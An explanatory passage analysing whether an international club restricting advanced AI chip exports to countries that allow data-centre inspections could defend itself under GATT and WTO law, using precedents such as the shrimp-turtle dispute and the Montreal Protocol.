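Suppose the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agree to trade advanced AI chips only with countries that let inspectors into their large data centres. India refuses and can no longer buy the chips.

India would have a strong claim under GATT, because the club restricts exports and gives other countries an advantage on a condition that India does not meet. India never signed the club's treaty, so it keeps its GATT rights, and the club would need a defence against the claim.

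| Possible defence | Would it work against India? |
|---|---|
| A WTO waiver | Yes, but India could block the consensus |
| GATT's exception for regional trade agreements | No. It covers free trade areas and customs unions that free nearly all trade between their members |
| The security exception | Probably not, unless the chips supplied India's armed forces or there was a serious crisis with India |
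| A UN Security Council decision | Yes, but China, Russia or another permanent member could veto it |
| GATT's exception for protecting life | Perhaps, depending on how the club works |

The diamond waiver succeeded because most of the countries that trade rough diamonds had joined the scheme, and nobody wanted to defend rebels' diamond sales. A chip club that left out China and India would not have that consensus.

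The best guide to the exception for protecting life is a dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban, partly because the United States required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted programmes that worked as well as its own and offered talks to the complaining countries. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

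The club should therefore negotiate with India before cutting it off, and accept another form of checking if it is equally effective. Its members would also have to open their own data centres to the same inspections, to avoid the uneven treatment that counted against China in the rare earths case.

India might argue that chips that report their location would restrict trade less. The club could reply that a chip's location does not show whether someone is using it to train a dangerous model. It would struggle more to explain why an Indian company that welcomes inspectors cannot buy chips just because its government has not signed. The Montreal Protocol lets its members trade with a country outside the treaty if that country can show it follows the rules. The club could do the same for individual data centres if the Indian government let inspectors in. This exception would weaken the best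 legal argument against the club, but it would also give governments less reason to join.

If inspectors copied a developer's code or passed its secrets to a rival, the club's members could face claims under TRIPS or a source code clause. Inspectors could instead count chips and read power meters, which would avoid most of that risk but reveal less about what the chips are computing.
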